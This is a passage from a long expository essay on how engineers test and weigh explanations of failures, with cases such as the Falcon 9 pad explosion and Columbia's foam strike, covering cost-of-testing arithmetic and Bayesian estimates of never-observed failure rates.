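Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, was quickly drawn to the idea that somebody had shot the rocket, according to Futurism. Some evidence supported this. The rocket first ruptured about 200 feet above the ground, on the side facing a building about a mile away, according to reporting by the journalist Eric Berger quoted on the discussion site Hacker News. SpaceX's main competitor, United Launch Alliance, leased that building, and a video showed a flash on its roof.

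SpaceX engineers tested the hypothesis by shooting at helium tanks in Texas to see whether a bullet could cause a similar explosion. A site manager asked to inspect the roof and was refused, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Elon Musk suspects that Falcon 9 rocket was blown up by sniper*. The company also gave federal authorities video and audio recordings. On 13 October 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration wrote to SpaceX's lawyer, Tim Hughes, that the FBI had looked into the matter and found no sign of sabotage or any other crime, according to Xataka On's *An explosion, a sniper and an ongoing feud*. The letter became public only when Berger obtained it through a freedom of information request and reported on it in May 2025.

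The letter does not prove that nobody fired a shot, particularly if the FBI relied on analysis and footage that SpaceX had supplied. Behind the Black, a space blog, gave other reasons to doubt that a sniper was responsible. It pointed out that the building was near the limit of a heavy rifle's effective range and that the rocket's lower stage would have been an easier target. It also argued that investigators were right to check the idea and would be right to drop it once it failed the check. If they had kept the idea by supposing that the sniper had left no trace, they would have made it untestable.

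A better-tested explanation did most to displace the sniper theory. The helium vessels had aluminium liners wrapped in carbon fibre, and they sat in extremely cold liquid oxygen. In October 2016 SpaceX announced that, in tests in Texas, it had made a vessel fail solely by the way it loaded the helium. In its final account, in January 2017, it reported that recovered vessels had buckles in their liners, where oxygen could collect underneath the carbon fibre. As the vessel filled, the pressure could trap the oxygen there, and friction or a breaking fibre could ignite it. The helium was cold enough to freeze some of the oxygen, which made trapping more likely.

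Both sets of experiments tested whether something could burst a helium vessel. The loading tests were more informative because SpaceX was certainly loading helium that morning, whereas nobody knew whether anyone had fired a gun. Even if a bullet had destroyed a tank in a way that exactly matched the failure, the company would still have needed evidence that someone had shot at the rocket.

### What a reproduction test can show

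If engineers reproduce a failure using the mechanism they suspect, they have shown that the mechanism can cause such a failure under the test conditions. To conclude that it caused the original failure, they also need to show that those conditions existed at the time and that the mechanism fits the evidence left behind better than other possible mechanisms do.

A test can reproduce a failure through the wrong mechanism. On six occasions in Boeing's rig, ice blocked the mesh screen at the pump inlet and restricted the flow. This reproduced fuel starvation by ice, but almost certainly not in the way it happened on Flight 38. Each blockage set off the low-pressure warning, which had stayed off during the flight, and the engineers thought the blockages resulted from how they had added the water.

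A failed test usually shows less than a successful one, which proves that a mechanism works under some conditions, because the mechanism might still work on another attempt or under other conditions. The three-hour test released no ice, and if Boeing had stopped there, the explanation would have looked weaker than it was.

The difference can be put into numbers, which are invented here. Suppose engineers think it 50% likely that a mechanism can cause a certain failure. If it can, each run on their imperfect rig has a 30% chance of reproducing the failure. If it can't, some quirk of the rig will produce a convincing imitation 2% of the time. Then:

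- after one success, the odds are multiplied by 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, and the probability rises from 50% to 94%;
- after one failure, the odds are multiplied by 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71, and the probability falls from 50% to 42%.

Lowering the probability to 6% would take about eight failed runs in a row, assuming the runs fail independently. If all eight leave out the same essential condition, as the Navy's early tests of the *Iowa*'s powder bags did, the last seven add very little evidence.

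Engineers can get strong evidence against an explanation by testing its worst case. The Flight 38 investigators considered whether ice behind a valve in the fuel system could have held the valve nearly shut. They found that even with the largest piece of ice the housing could hold, the valve opened far enough to pass at least 18,000 pounds of fuel an hour, three times what the right engine had received. No smaller piece could have restricted the flow more, so they did not need to test every size.

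### The best explanation for a purpose

Philosophers call the reasoning in these cases inference to the best explanation. *IBE in engineering science* (González Barman and van Eck, 2020) describes its usual form as an argument with three premises: a fact that needs explaining, a list of possible explanations, and a claim that one of them is better than the others. Investigators who reason this way rank the possible explanations, so they can accept one without refuting all the others.

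Engineers judge which explanation is better partly by evidence and partly by what philosophers call explanatory virtues. González Barman and van Eck discuss four of these virtues. A simple explanation assumes few separate causes, and a coherent one fits what engineers already know about similar machines. A deep explanation describes what would have happened if various things had been different. A complete one accounts for most of the symptoms, including the important ones. These virtues can conflict, because adding causes makes an explanation deeper but less simple.

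Probability sometimes supports choosing the simpler explanation. In one example, two light bulbs, wired separately to the same supply, both go dark. If each bulb has a 1 in 100 chance of being broken, independently of the other, the chance that both are broken is 1 in 10,000. A power failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance is ten times as likely. The AAIB reasoned in much the same way about two engines that failed seven seconds apart.

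The main case is Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 after sending 24 automatic fault messages. Some experts suggested lightning, but that explanation was not very coherent, since lightning strikes many airliners every year without bringing them down. It also left some of the messages unexplained. In 2010, before anyone had found the flight recorders, engineers and pilots working on a television documentary proposed that ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had then switched off, and the pilots had let the speed drift until the wings stalled. The team thought the aircraft might have rolled onto its side, which would have made recovery very hard.

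The recorders, found two years after the crash, confirmed that the tubes had been blocked. But they also showed that the pilots had never understood they were stalling, and that one of them had repeatedly held the nose up. González Barman and van Eck treat the case as a success for inference to the best explanation, and much of it was. The team correctly identified the blocked tubes with the help of a fault message, but it was wrong about the last minutes in the cockpit, for which it had no record.

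The best explanation also depends on what someone wants it for. González Barman and van Eck give the example of the Samsung phones that caught fire in 2016. A short circuit may explain why someone's Samsung phone exploded when her Samsung laptop didn't, while inadequate safety checks at Samsung may explain why it exploded when her iPhone didn't. They argue that engineers also want an explanation to help predict how a changed version of the machine would behave, a virtue they call redesign utility.

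For engineers, the most useful explanation of Flight 38 is that soft ice could clog the heat exchanger, because they can redesign the exchanger. A court deciding who should pay would care more that the exchanger had met every certification requirement, and that none covered this danger because nobody had recognised it. Under British regulations, the AAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame.

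These two explanations of Flight 38 are compatible, so investigators can use whichever one suits their question. They can't choose that way between a bullet and trapped oxygen as explanations of the Falcon 9 explosion, because those two are incompatible. SpaceX had an interest in each. A sniper would have cleared its rocket of blame for a second failure in little more than a year, while trapped oxygen gave its engineers something to fix. The company first had to know that the problem was oxygen and not a gunman. It then named several credible causes, all involving oxygen trapped in the buckles, and changed the way it loaded helium to guard against all of them.

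## How seriously to take an explanation nobody has tested

SpaceX's engineers took the sniper theory seriously enough to shoot at helium tanks, but they didn't have to believe it first. Someone who asks colleagues to "take an explanation seriously" may want any of four things from them:

- to think it possible, meaning that nothing they know rules it out;
- to think it worth investigating, meaning that the answer would repay the effort of finding out;
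- to believe it, meaning that they think it is true or at least probably true;
- to act as if it were true, for example by replacing the suspected part.

An investigator can act on an explanation without being sure it is right. The Mars Observer board did not claim to know that leaking oxidiser had destroyed the spacecraft, but it told NASA to correct the plumbing. Engineers can also believe that a fault caused an accident and do nothing about it, because nobody will build that machine again.

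People who confuse these attitudes make two opposite mistakes. Some show that an explanation is possible and then talk as if everyone had to act on it. Others refuse to check an explanation because they don't believe it, even though checking it might change their minds.

### Acceptance and pursuit

The American philosopher Larry Laudan wrote that scientists take many attitudes to a theory, "including accepting, rejecting, pursuing, and entertaining" it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops his distinction between accepting an idea and pursuing it. Scientists who accept an idea treat it as true, while those who pursue it state it precisely, draw out its consequences and test them. In the paper's definition, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, pursuing an idea does not involve believing it or even thinking it probable. Investigators can therefore pursue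 several incompatible explanations at once, and can do so for reasons too weak to justify accepting them, such as an analogy with another accident.

Laudan used the distinction to deal with what he and Rachel Laudan called the problem of innovation. If scientists worked only with well-tested theories, no new theory could get started, because new theories have had few tests. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend thought that demanding a guarantee of success before allowing research is "putting the cart before the horse", since only the research can provide one.

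Fischer (2026) argues in *Scientific Promise* that scientists can have good reasons to expect progress from a theory before they have good reasons to believe it, so they need not rely on hope alone. When Copernicus began to argue that the Earth goes round the Sun, he had no finished theory to compare with the old one. He judged that more work on the old theory was unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better.

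Philosophers call an idea "pursuitworthy" if it deserves this kind of effort. Charles Sanders Peirce, a founder of American pragmatism, treated choosing which hypotheses to pursue as a problem of economics. Hypotheses come in an "overwhelming flood", he wrote, and testing each one takes time, energy and money. The philosopher McKaughan, quoted in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025), summarizes Peirce's view as giving priority to a hypothesis if testing it would be "easy, of potential interest, and informative". By this standard the hypothesis need not be probable, so an investigator might test an unlikely explanation first because the test takes only an afternoon.

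If two ideas would take the same effort, Duerr and Fischer recommend the one with the larger expected gain in knowledge, and if the expected gains are equal, the one that takes less effort. Usually both effort and expected gain differ, and then Duerr and Fischer think scientists need judgement more than a formula. Fischer adds that a project can be worth pursuing in itself and still have to wait because another project is better.

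Fischer mostly sets aside benefits other than knowledge, which is reasonable in a book about how science advances. But accident investigators test explanations largely to prevent the next accident. This makes part of their problem easier, because the harm from an accident is often simpler to estimate than the value of a discovery.

### What a test is worth

Suppose engineers think there is a 2% probability that a machine has a certain fault. If the fault is real and they ignore it, it will cost them 500 (in thousands of dollars, say). A repair costs 15. A perfect test, which always reveals whether the fault is there, costs 1. Their average costs are:

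- ignoring the fault: 0.02 × 500 = 10;
- repairing without a test: 15;
- testing, then repairing only if the fault is there: 1 + 0.02 × 15 = 1.3.

The engineers should test for the fault even though they are 98% sure it isn't there. They should not repair the machine before testing, because that would cost even more than ignoring the problem.

If the probability is only 0.01%, ignoring the fault loses 0.05 on average and testing loses just over 1, so testing is no longer worthwhile even though the fault is still possible.

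For any probability p, ignoring the fault costs 500p and testing first costs 1 + 15p. Testing is cheaper than ignoring when p is above 1/485, and repairing at once is cheaper than testing only when p is above 14/15:

| Probability of the fault | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.2% | Ignore it |
| About 0.2% to 93% | Test first |
| Above about 93% | Repair without testing |

Because the middle range is so wide, an engineer who thinks the fault 1% likely and a colleague who thinks it 50% likely should both want the test. Sterpetti and Bertolaso argue in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives* that unconceived alternatives make it impossible to assign objective probabilities, so researchers also have to judge how plausible a hypothesis is. That judgement may be enough here, because the engineers only need a good reason to think the fault's probability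 is above 0.2%.

The test doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose it misses a real fault 20% of the time and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound machines. The average cost of testing first is then:

1 + 0.02 × (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 500) + 0.98 × 0.1 × 15 ≈ 4.7

That is still less than half the cost of ignoring the fault. But even a perfect test wastes money if its result can't change what anyone does. If repair is impossible, ignoring the fault costs 10 and testing for it costs 11. In January 2003, NASA managers used this argument against photographing a damaged space shuttle.

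### The foam strike on Columbia

The shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, and they had no clear view of the impact. One tracking camera had lost the shuttle, one was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing.

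The engineers had to decide, before there was any failure to explain, whether the foam might have damaged the wing badly enough to let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Heat-resistant tiles covered most of the wing's underside, and panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon protected its front edge.

The official investigation's account, republished by Spaceflight Now, describes how a Debris Assessment Team of engineers from NASA and its contractors studied the strike. The team's estimates of the foam's size and speed later proved very accurate. To predict the damage to the tiles, the team used a mathematical model called Crater, which engineers had calibrated with debris of about three cubic inches. The team thought this piece was up to 640 times as large, and investigators later put the figure at 400. Nobody had used Crater to assess a strike during a mission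 before.

The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this result because the model had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and because it did not include the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But nobody had checked whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger.

The team's analysis of the carbon panels was less thorough. It used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing ice at the panels. The formula predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. The analysts concluded that foam, being less dense than ice, would not break through at angles up to 21 degrees. This new limit was just high enough to rule out a breach in that scenario, and they did no further analysis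 of the panels.

Every member of the team wanted to see the wing, and they were right not to trust models so far outside their calibrated range. But an alarming result from an unreliable model should leave engineers unsure, and guessing how far off the model was doesn't make the result reassuring.

### Three requests for pictures

The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit. On 17 January Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to arrange for pictures. On 21 January a manager at NASA's main shuttle contractor asked another NASA manager what it would take to get them. The same day Rodney Rocha, NASA's co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, requested them through his engineering department.

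The military began to prepare on 22 January, after Hale called, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had asked several colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether there was a "requirement" for pictures, and none of those she asked knew of one.

According to notes that investigators obtained, Ham said NASA was no longer pursuing the pictures because "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". This would have been a good reason if true, but managers had not looked into what they could do about a damaged wing. An engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center worried that damage near the landing gear might leave two tyres flat, and simulations suggested that the crew could survive such a landing. A colleague pointed out that controllers might now have an alternative to telling the crew to bail out. So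 for at least one kind of damage, the crew's best course depended on what had happened to the shuttle.

Ham was also concerned that turning the shuttle towards the cameras would interrupt its experiments, and managers said that earlier pictures had not been very good. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

The debris team's contractor co-chair learned that managers would ask for pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before managers would ask for them. This is the demand that Feyerabend complained about. NASA engineers, who normally had to prove that a flight was safe, now had to prove that it was unsafe.

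The managers had reasons to doubt that the foam was dangerous. Shuttles had lost foam on earlier flights and landed safely, and Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they regarded as an expert on the tiles, told them that any damage would only mean repairs after landing. But he was not an expert on the carbon panels. After foam hit a booster on a flight in October 2002, managers had cleared the next shuttle to fly, and Ham now called the reasoning behind that decision "lousy" in an email. This record could justify thinking a disaster unlikely, but not so unlikely that nobody should look, when seven lives were at stake and a test would use some fuel and take a few hours away from experiments.

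Schomburg asked Boeing's analysts why they wanted pictures. They told him something the size of a large cooler had hit the shuttle at 500 miles per hour. When he pressed them for more reasons, they said that if something went terribly wrong, they would at least know what had happened. Pictures would have helped investigators diagnose the failure even if they couldn't have saved the crew, much as a working transmitter would have helped after the loss of Mars Observer.

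On 24 January the team reported that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and stressed how uncertain that conclusion was. The official minutes of that day's management meeting left out the discussion of the foam. *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February, 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing everyone aboard.

### The test of July 2003

The foam was now the leading explanation for the disaster, but nobody had tested it. In May, the investigators announced that damaged thermal panels had led to the breakup, but they were not yet prepared to blame the foam (The Washington Times, 2003). Many people at NASA found it hard to believe that something so light could break a carbon panel.

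The investigators had testers reproduce the foam strike with a gas gun previously used to test aircraft against bird strikes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the testers practised on fibreglass panels because spare carbon panels were scarce and each could be hit only once, since hidden damage might distort a second result. The first carbon panel they hit, number 6 from the shuttle *Discovery*, developed a 5.5-inch crack, which probably would not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage.

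By then sensor data and wreckage pointed to panel 8 as the most likely site of the damage. In July the testers mounted a panel 8 that had flown 26 missions on *Atlantis*, with real carbon panels beside it. They turned the gun so that a full edge of the foam block would strike the panel, and fired 1.67 pounds of foam at 777 feet per second. The foam made a hole about 16 by 17 inches.

The hole refuted the belief that foam couldn't break a panel. It does not show that every such strike would, because the testers aimed at the spot where they calculated that the foam would load the panel most heavily. The evidence that foam did break *Columbia*'s panel came from the film, the sensors and the wreckage. The test also helped explain why an object had drifted away from *Columbia* on its second day in orbit. Large pieces of the test panel lodged inside the wing, and similar pieces could later have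 floated out of *Columbia*'s wing.

The board also investigated explanations it did not come to believe. When the shuttle's boosters separated, devices called bolt catchers trapped pieces of the explosive bolts that had held the boosters on. A broken catcher could have thrown metal at the wing, and radar had picked up an unidentified object of about the right size. The board had some catchers tested, and every one failed below the expected load. It still thought this explanation unlikely, because such a heavy impact would probably have registered on the shuttle's sensors and the evidence for the foam was overwhelming. But it recommended that NASA test and certify the catchers.

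### Inventing an explanation and a probability

Even after *Columbia*, engineers can't investigate every worry about a possible disaster, because people can invent worries faster than anyone can test them. The arithmetic of testing is also easy to exploit. If the loss is L instead of 500, the perfect test is worth running whenever p is above 1 / (L − 15). For a loss of a billion, a probability of about one in a billion is enough. So anyone who wants attention for an invented explanation can describe an enormous disaster and ask others to admit that its probability is "non-trivial".

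The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this move, which he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. His target is an argument for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. Some longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If this is true, surviving the next few centuries could secure an enormous future. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. Some defenders answer that even a 1% chance of so much value would justify their conclusion. He has three complaints about this answer:

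1. Anyone can play the same game with a rival hypothesis. Perhaps everybody in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Inventing more hypotheses can't settle which deserve attention, so people have to argue about how likely each one is.
2. Very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the distant future, because there are countless such claims and most of them exclude one another. The strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis also combine several claims, including that the risk will fall to a ten-thousandth of its present level or less and stay there for perhaps a million years.
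3. The move gets expensive when people repeat it. If an argument needs six independent claims and each has a 1% probability, the chance that all of them are true is one in a trillion.

Thorstad concludes that people who want others to accept a non-trivial probability should give substantial evidence for it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said his 1% was only an illustration. His point was that showing that a hypothesis is probably false does not show that it is safe to neglect, and that critics of longtermism often overlook this. He also denied that the burden of proof falls on one side, because people disagree about what is implausible to begin with and Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default. He argued that refusing to give any probability amounts to giving the hypothesis no weight.

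Others disagreed about the carols. One commenter thought the comparison unfair, since people want to survive and will work to reduce the risks, while nobody is working towards compulsory carols. Another defended Thorstad's caution with an example about gravity. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is −2. If 60% of a group of seven-year-olds guess −2, 20% guess −20 and 20% guess −200, the average guess is −45.2, mostly because of the 20% who guessed −200. Similarly, giving every idea a modest weight can let one idea with enormous stakes dominate the result.

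Yetter-Chappell is right that a hypothesis can matter even if it is probably false, and *Columbia*'s managers made the mistake he describes. Very low probabilities also deserve some suspicion, because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. But Thorstad is right that a probability without evidence is no reason to act. The debris team would have met his standard, because it had film of the strike, good estimates of the foam's size and speed, and two models, however unreliable, that predicted serious damage. The managers wanted something close to proof, which is far more than Thorstad asks for.

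In such disputes, investigators can also run a test, which people arguing about the distant future often can't do. If two engineers with very different priors agree on a test, the result should bring their views closer together.

### Which untested explanations deserve a test

A known mechanism is one reason to take an untested explanation seriously, because it makes the explanation more probable before any test. Foam had damaged tiles on earlier shuttle flights, and engineers could estimate how hard the piece that struck Columbia had hit. But investigators who insist on a precedent for the whole mechanism will miss some unprecedented failures, and would have dismissed ice as the cause of the British Airways Flight 38 crash. A fairer standard is whether each step of the proposed mechanism is consistent with known physics.

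The explanation should also make a prediction that could fail. If the foam had made a large hole, a sharp picture of the part of the wing it hit should have shown the hole, and a picture showing no damage would have been strong evidence against the idea. The claim that the foam weakened the wing in a way no picture or inspection could reveal is untestable, so no test of it is worth running, however terrible the possible disaster.

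An explanation gains support when it fits details that its rivals leave unexplained. Suppose an explanation starts at 2% and makes some odd detail five times as probable as its rivals do. Bayes' rule then raises it to about 9%, which is too low to believe it but may be high enough to justify a more expensive test. Investigators should be wary of details that the explanation's inventor already knew, because people can design a story to fit them. Engineers worried about *Columbia*'s left wing about two weeks before sensors in that wing began to fail, so they could not have designed their explanation to fit those failures.

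Finally, the test should cost little relative to what is at stake. In the earlier example, a perfect test that cost 5 instead of 1 would be worth running only if the fault were at least 1% likely. Even an inexpensive test isn't worth running if nobody can interpret its result, and Fischer counts a clear signal and a simple design among the virtues that make an experiment worth pursuing. The costs of a hundred inexpensive tests can also add up, so investigators still have to decide which to run first.

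Sometimes engineers can't afford a test and have to choose between repairing the suspected fault and leaving it alone. If the repair costs 15 and the fault could cause a loss of 500, they should make the repair when the fault is more than 3% likely, even if the repair will probably turn out to be unnecessary.

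## Estimating the chance of a failure that has never happened

To decide whether to ignore a suspected fault, test for it or repair it, engineers need at least a rough idea of how likely a failure is. The obvious estimate, the number of past failures divided by the number of trials, is zero for a failure that has never happened, whether the machine has run twice or two million times. But a rocket can still fail after two successful flights.

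### What a clean record supports

Suppose a machine has the same unknown probability p of failing every time it runs, and no run affects another. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. By Bayes' rule, n successes then give each value of p a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next run fails is the weighted average of p. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, this is:

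∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record gives the same answer. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. Using this prior is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success, so the estimate becomes 0.5 / (n + 1).

Statisticians can also calculate an upper limit for p by finding the value at which a record with no failures becomes surprising. If they count a chance of 5% or less as surprising, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A medical article, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends the rule to every practising surgeon, since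 a new operation that has gone well in every patient so far can still be dangerous.

| Successes, no failures | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 95% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.25% | 1.5% |

For 20 successes, the rule of three gives a limit of 15%, close to the exact 13.9%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typing errors in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than 15% of pages have one. The exact limit is much higher than the two estimates because it is the highest failure rate at which a machine would still get through 20 runs without a failure at least one time in 20.

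The first row has no evidence, so the estimate depends entirely on the prior. Laplace and Jeffreys both get 50% because their priors give success and failure equal weight. Nobody would use this figure for the first flight of a new airliner, because we already know something about other airliners.

### Choosing a prior

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that statisticians should put such knowledge into the prior. The common "uninformative" priors, which many statisticians prefer because they seem objective, give different estimates when no failures have been observed, as the table shows. They also put half their weight on failure rates above 50%, which is absurd for most machines and medicines.

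Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for its risk, twelve times the old rate. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients, the average estimated risk fell to 0.022%.

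That fall is surprisingly large. The old agent would also have had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The average fell mainly because it had been raised by a small chance that the new agent was much worse, and the record made that even less likely. A prior with the same average but a different shape would have led to a different estimate.

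Choosing the upper limit to be cautious can also backfire when estimating a false-alarm rate, because a high estimate makes an alarm easier to dismiss. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 1 in 4,300, which would make the probability that she had the disorder under 2%. An estimate based on experts' knowledge of the test was 1 in 14,000, which raised that probability to 5.3%. Engineers have the same problem when a new sensor gives its first warning.

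### Trials that are not alike

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and that the probability of failure stays the same. New machines often break both assumptions.

Some systems get worse with use. After *Titan* had reached the *Titanic* 13 times, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of failure on the next dive at 1 in 15, as if the hull were still as strong as on its first. Others work well only under certain conditions. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives the example of the space shuttle's boosters before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. How often hot gas leaked past their rubber seals depended on the air temperature, so a good record in warm weather was little evidence of how the seals would perform on a cold morning. Trials can also share a flaw. Many flights by young Boeing 737s were not independent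 tests of what would happen to an old one, because their joints had not yet corroded.

Machines also improve as engineers find and correct faults. Everett and Dezfuli tried to allow for this in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (2016). By their count, the Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times when the 19th rocket broke up, probably because a defective strut snapped at about a fifth of its certified load. Laplace's rule would have given a 5% chance of failure before that flight. After it, the rule gives 9.5%, or two failures (one real, one imaginary) in 21 flights (19 real, two imaginary).

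Everett and Dezfuli assumed instead that the probability of failure on flight number T is:

α × T^(−β)

Here α is the probability of failure on the first flight, and β measures how fast the rocket improves. If β is zero, the probability of failure stays the same from flight to flight. They treated α as completely unknown. For β they used a prior that peaks at 0.45, because the space shuttle and two other American rockets had improved at rates between 0.41 and 0.50. This gave a 6.2% chance of failure on the 20th flight.

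The forecast that the Falcon 9 would improve came from the prior, which was based on other rockets. The Falcon 9's only failure had come on its latest flight, so the value of β that best fitted its own record was just below zero, meaning that the rocket was getting slightly worse. The prior outweighed this, which is reasonable because one late failure could easily be chance.

### Which other rockets to count

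A reference class is a group of past cases whose failure rate is used to estimate that of a new case. American launch regulators need one because they must judge the danger to the public before a rocket's first flight. Their rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Probability of failure analysis*, requires the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights to account for all earlier rockets "developed and launched in similar circumstances", but leaves open which circumstances matter.

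Suppose a new company is about to launch its first rocket. One possible reference class is all space launches since 1980, about 6% of which failed, according to The Space Review's *First flight facts*. The same article also counts the first flights of new rockets separately, and distinguishes new companies from experienced ones. *Analysis and Data* (2013), by the launch-records firm Seradata, covers brand-new rockets since 1990. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018), written for NASA, uses a broader class that includes modified versions of existing rockets.

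| Reference class | Failures | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launches since 1980 | Not given (over 2,500 launches) | 6% | The Space Review |
| First two flights of new or modified American rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% | Cross and Vesely |
| First flights of new rockets, experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% | FAA |
| First flights of brand-new rockets, 2000–2013 | 3 of 10 | 30% | Seradata |
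| First flights of all new rockets, 1980–2002 | 14 of 29 | 48% | The Space Review |
| First flights of new rockets, new developers, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% | FAA |

The company could truthfully quote 6%, and a worried neighbour of the launch site 73%. The neighbour has the better case, because a beginner's first rocket resembles other beginners' first rockets more than it resembles a model with a hundred flights behind it. But the 73% comes from only 11 launches, so a couple of different outcomes would have changed it a lot.

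The counts also depend on what analysts call a failure. The FAA and The Space Review seem to have used the same 29 first flights, but The Space Review's percentages imply six failures by experienced companies where the FAA counts five. Seradata lists the Falcon 9's fourth flight as a failure, while Everett and Dezfuli count it as a success. Under the FAA's definition, a flight begins at liftoff, so the explosion of a Falcon 9 on its launch pad in September 2016 would not be part of the rocket's flight history. The FAA asks analysts to account separately for such an explosion if it could endanger the public.

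### Combining the class with the machine's own record

An analyst can combine the class's record with the rocket's own by taking the prior from the class and updating it with Bayes' rule as the rocket flies. The FAA guide cites a 2004 analysis by Guikema and Paté-Cornell as an example of Bayesian statistics that may be valid for a rocket with fewer than two flights. Once a rocket has flown twice, the agency also accepts Laplace's rule applied to the rocket's own record.

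To see how the update works, suppose an analyst gives the class the same weight as two flights, which is an arbitrary choice. For a new developer, this means starting with 2 × 8/11, or about 1.45, imaginary failures in two flights. For an experienced developer it means 2 × 5/18, or about 0.56. After n successes, the estimate is the number of imaginary failures divided by n + 2:

| Flights, all successful | New developer | Experienced developer |
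|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 28% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 2.5% |

After 20 flights the choice of class still matters, but the two estimates are only about four percentage points apart. If the analyst had counted all 11 beginners' flights at full weight, the estimate for the new developer after 20 successes would be 8/31, or 26%. The analyst therefore has to judge both which old cases to include and how similar they are to the new one.

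### The case for and against reference classes

The main advantage of a reference class is that it includes failures from every cause. Engineers usually calculate a new rocket's reliability by listing the ways it could fail and combining their probabilities. This leaves out the catch-all, the causes that nobody listed. Everett and Dezfuli call a calculated probability "scant evidence" of the real one. Cross and Vesely report that the chance of failure on a first flight can be ten times the calculated chance for a mature version of the same rocket, because early rockets still contain design mistakes and installation errors that later flights expose. A reference class of real first flights includes failures from those mistakes, even if nobody can name them.

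However, the class describes the past. The Space Review leaves out the rockets of the 1950s because engineers have learned so much since then. Seradata suggests that new rockets have kept getting more reliable, since only 3 of the 10 introduced from 2000 onwards failed on their first flight, compared with 8 of the 12 introduced in the 1990s. But if reliability had not changed and the 11 failures were distributed among the 22 rockets by chance, the later ten would have had three or fewer about one time in ten. The improvement may be real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

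A narrower class might be more relevant, but it soon has too few cases. The FAA suggests comparing rockets by design, development process, the team's experience, the operator's earlier vehicles and the country, but says that dividing so few launches this way may be impractical. Companies that quit after failures also drop out of the record. New developers' failure rate fell sharply to 33% on their third flight, but The Space Review points out that many of the worst developers had given up by then.

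New technology can cause failures even in a type of vehicle with a long flight history. The Boeing 787 belongs to a line of airliners with 14 generations and about 882 million hours of flight, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Odds Of The Next Rocket Failure Are Not Small*. The Atlas V rocket comes from a line with only about 200 successful launches. Yet even with aircraft, Paté-Cornell told BuzzFeed News, accidents increased when makers changed from propellers to jets. Cross and Vesely likewise warn that rockets with new technologies may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

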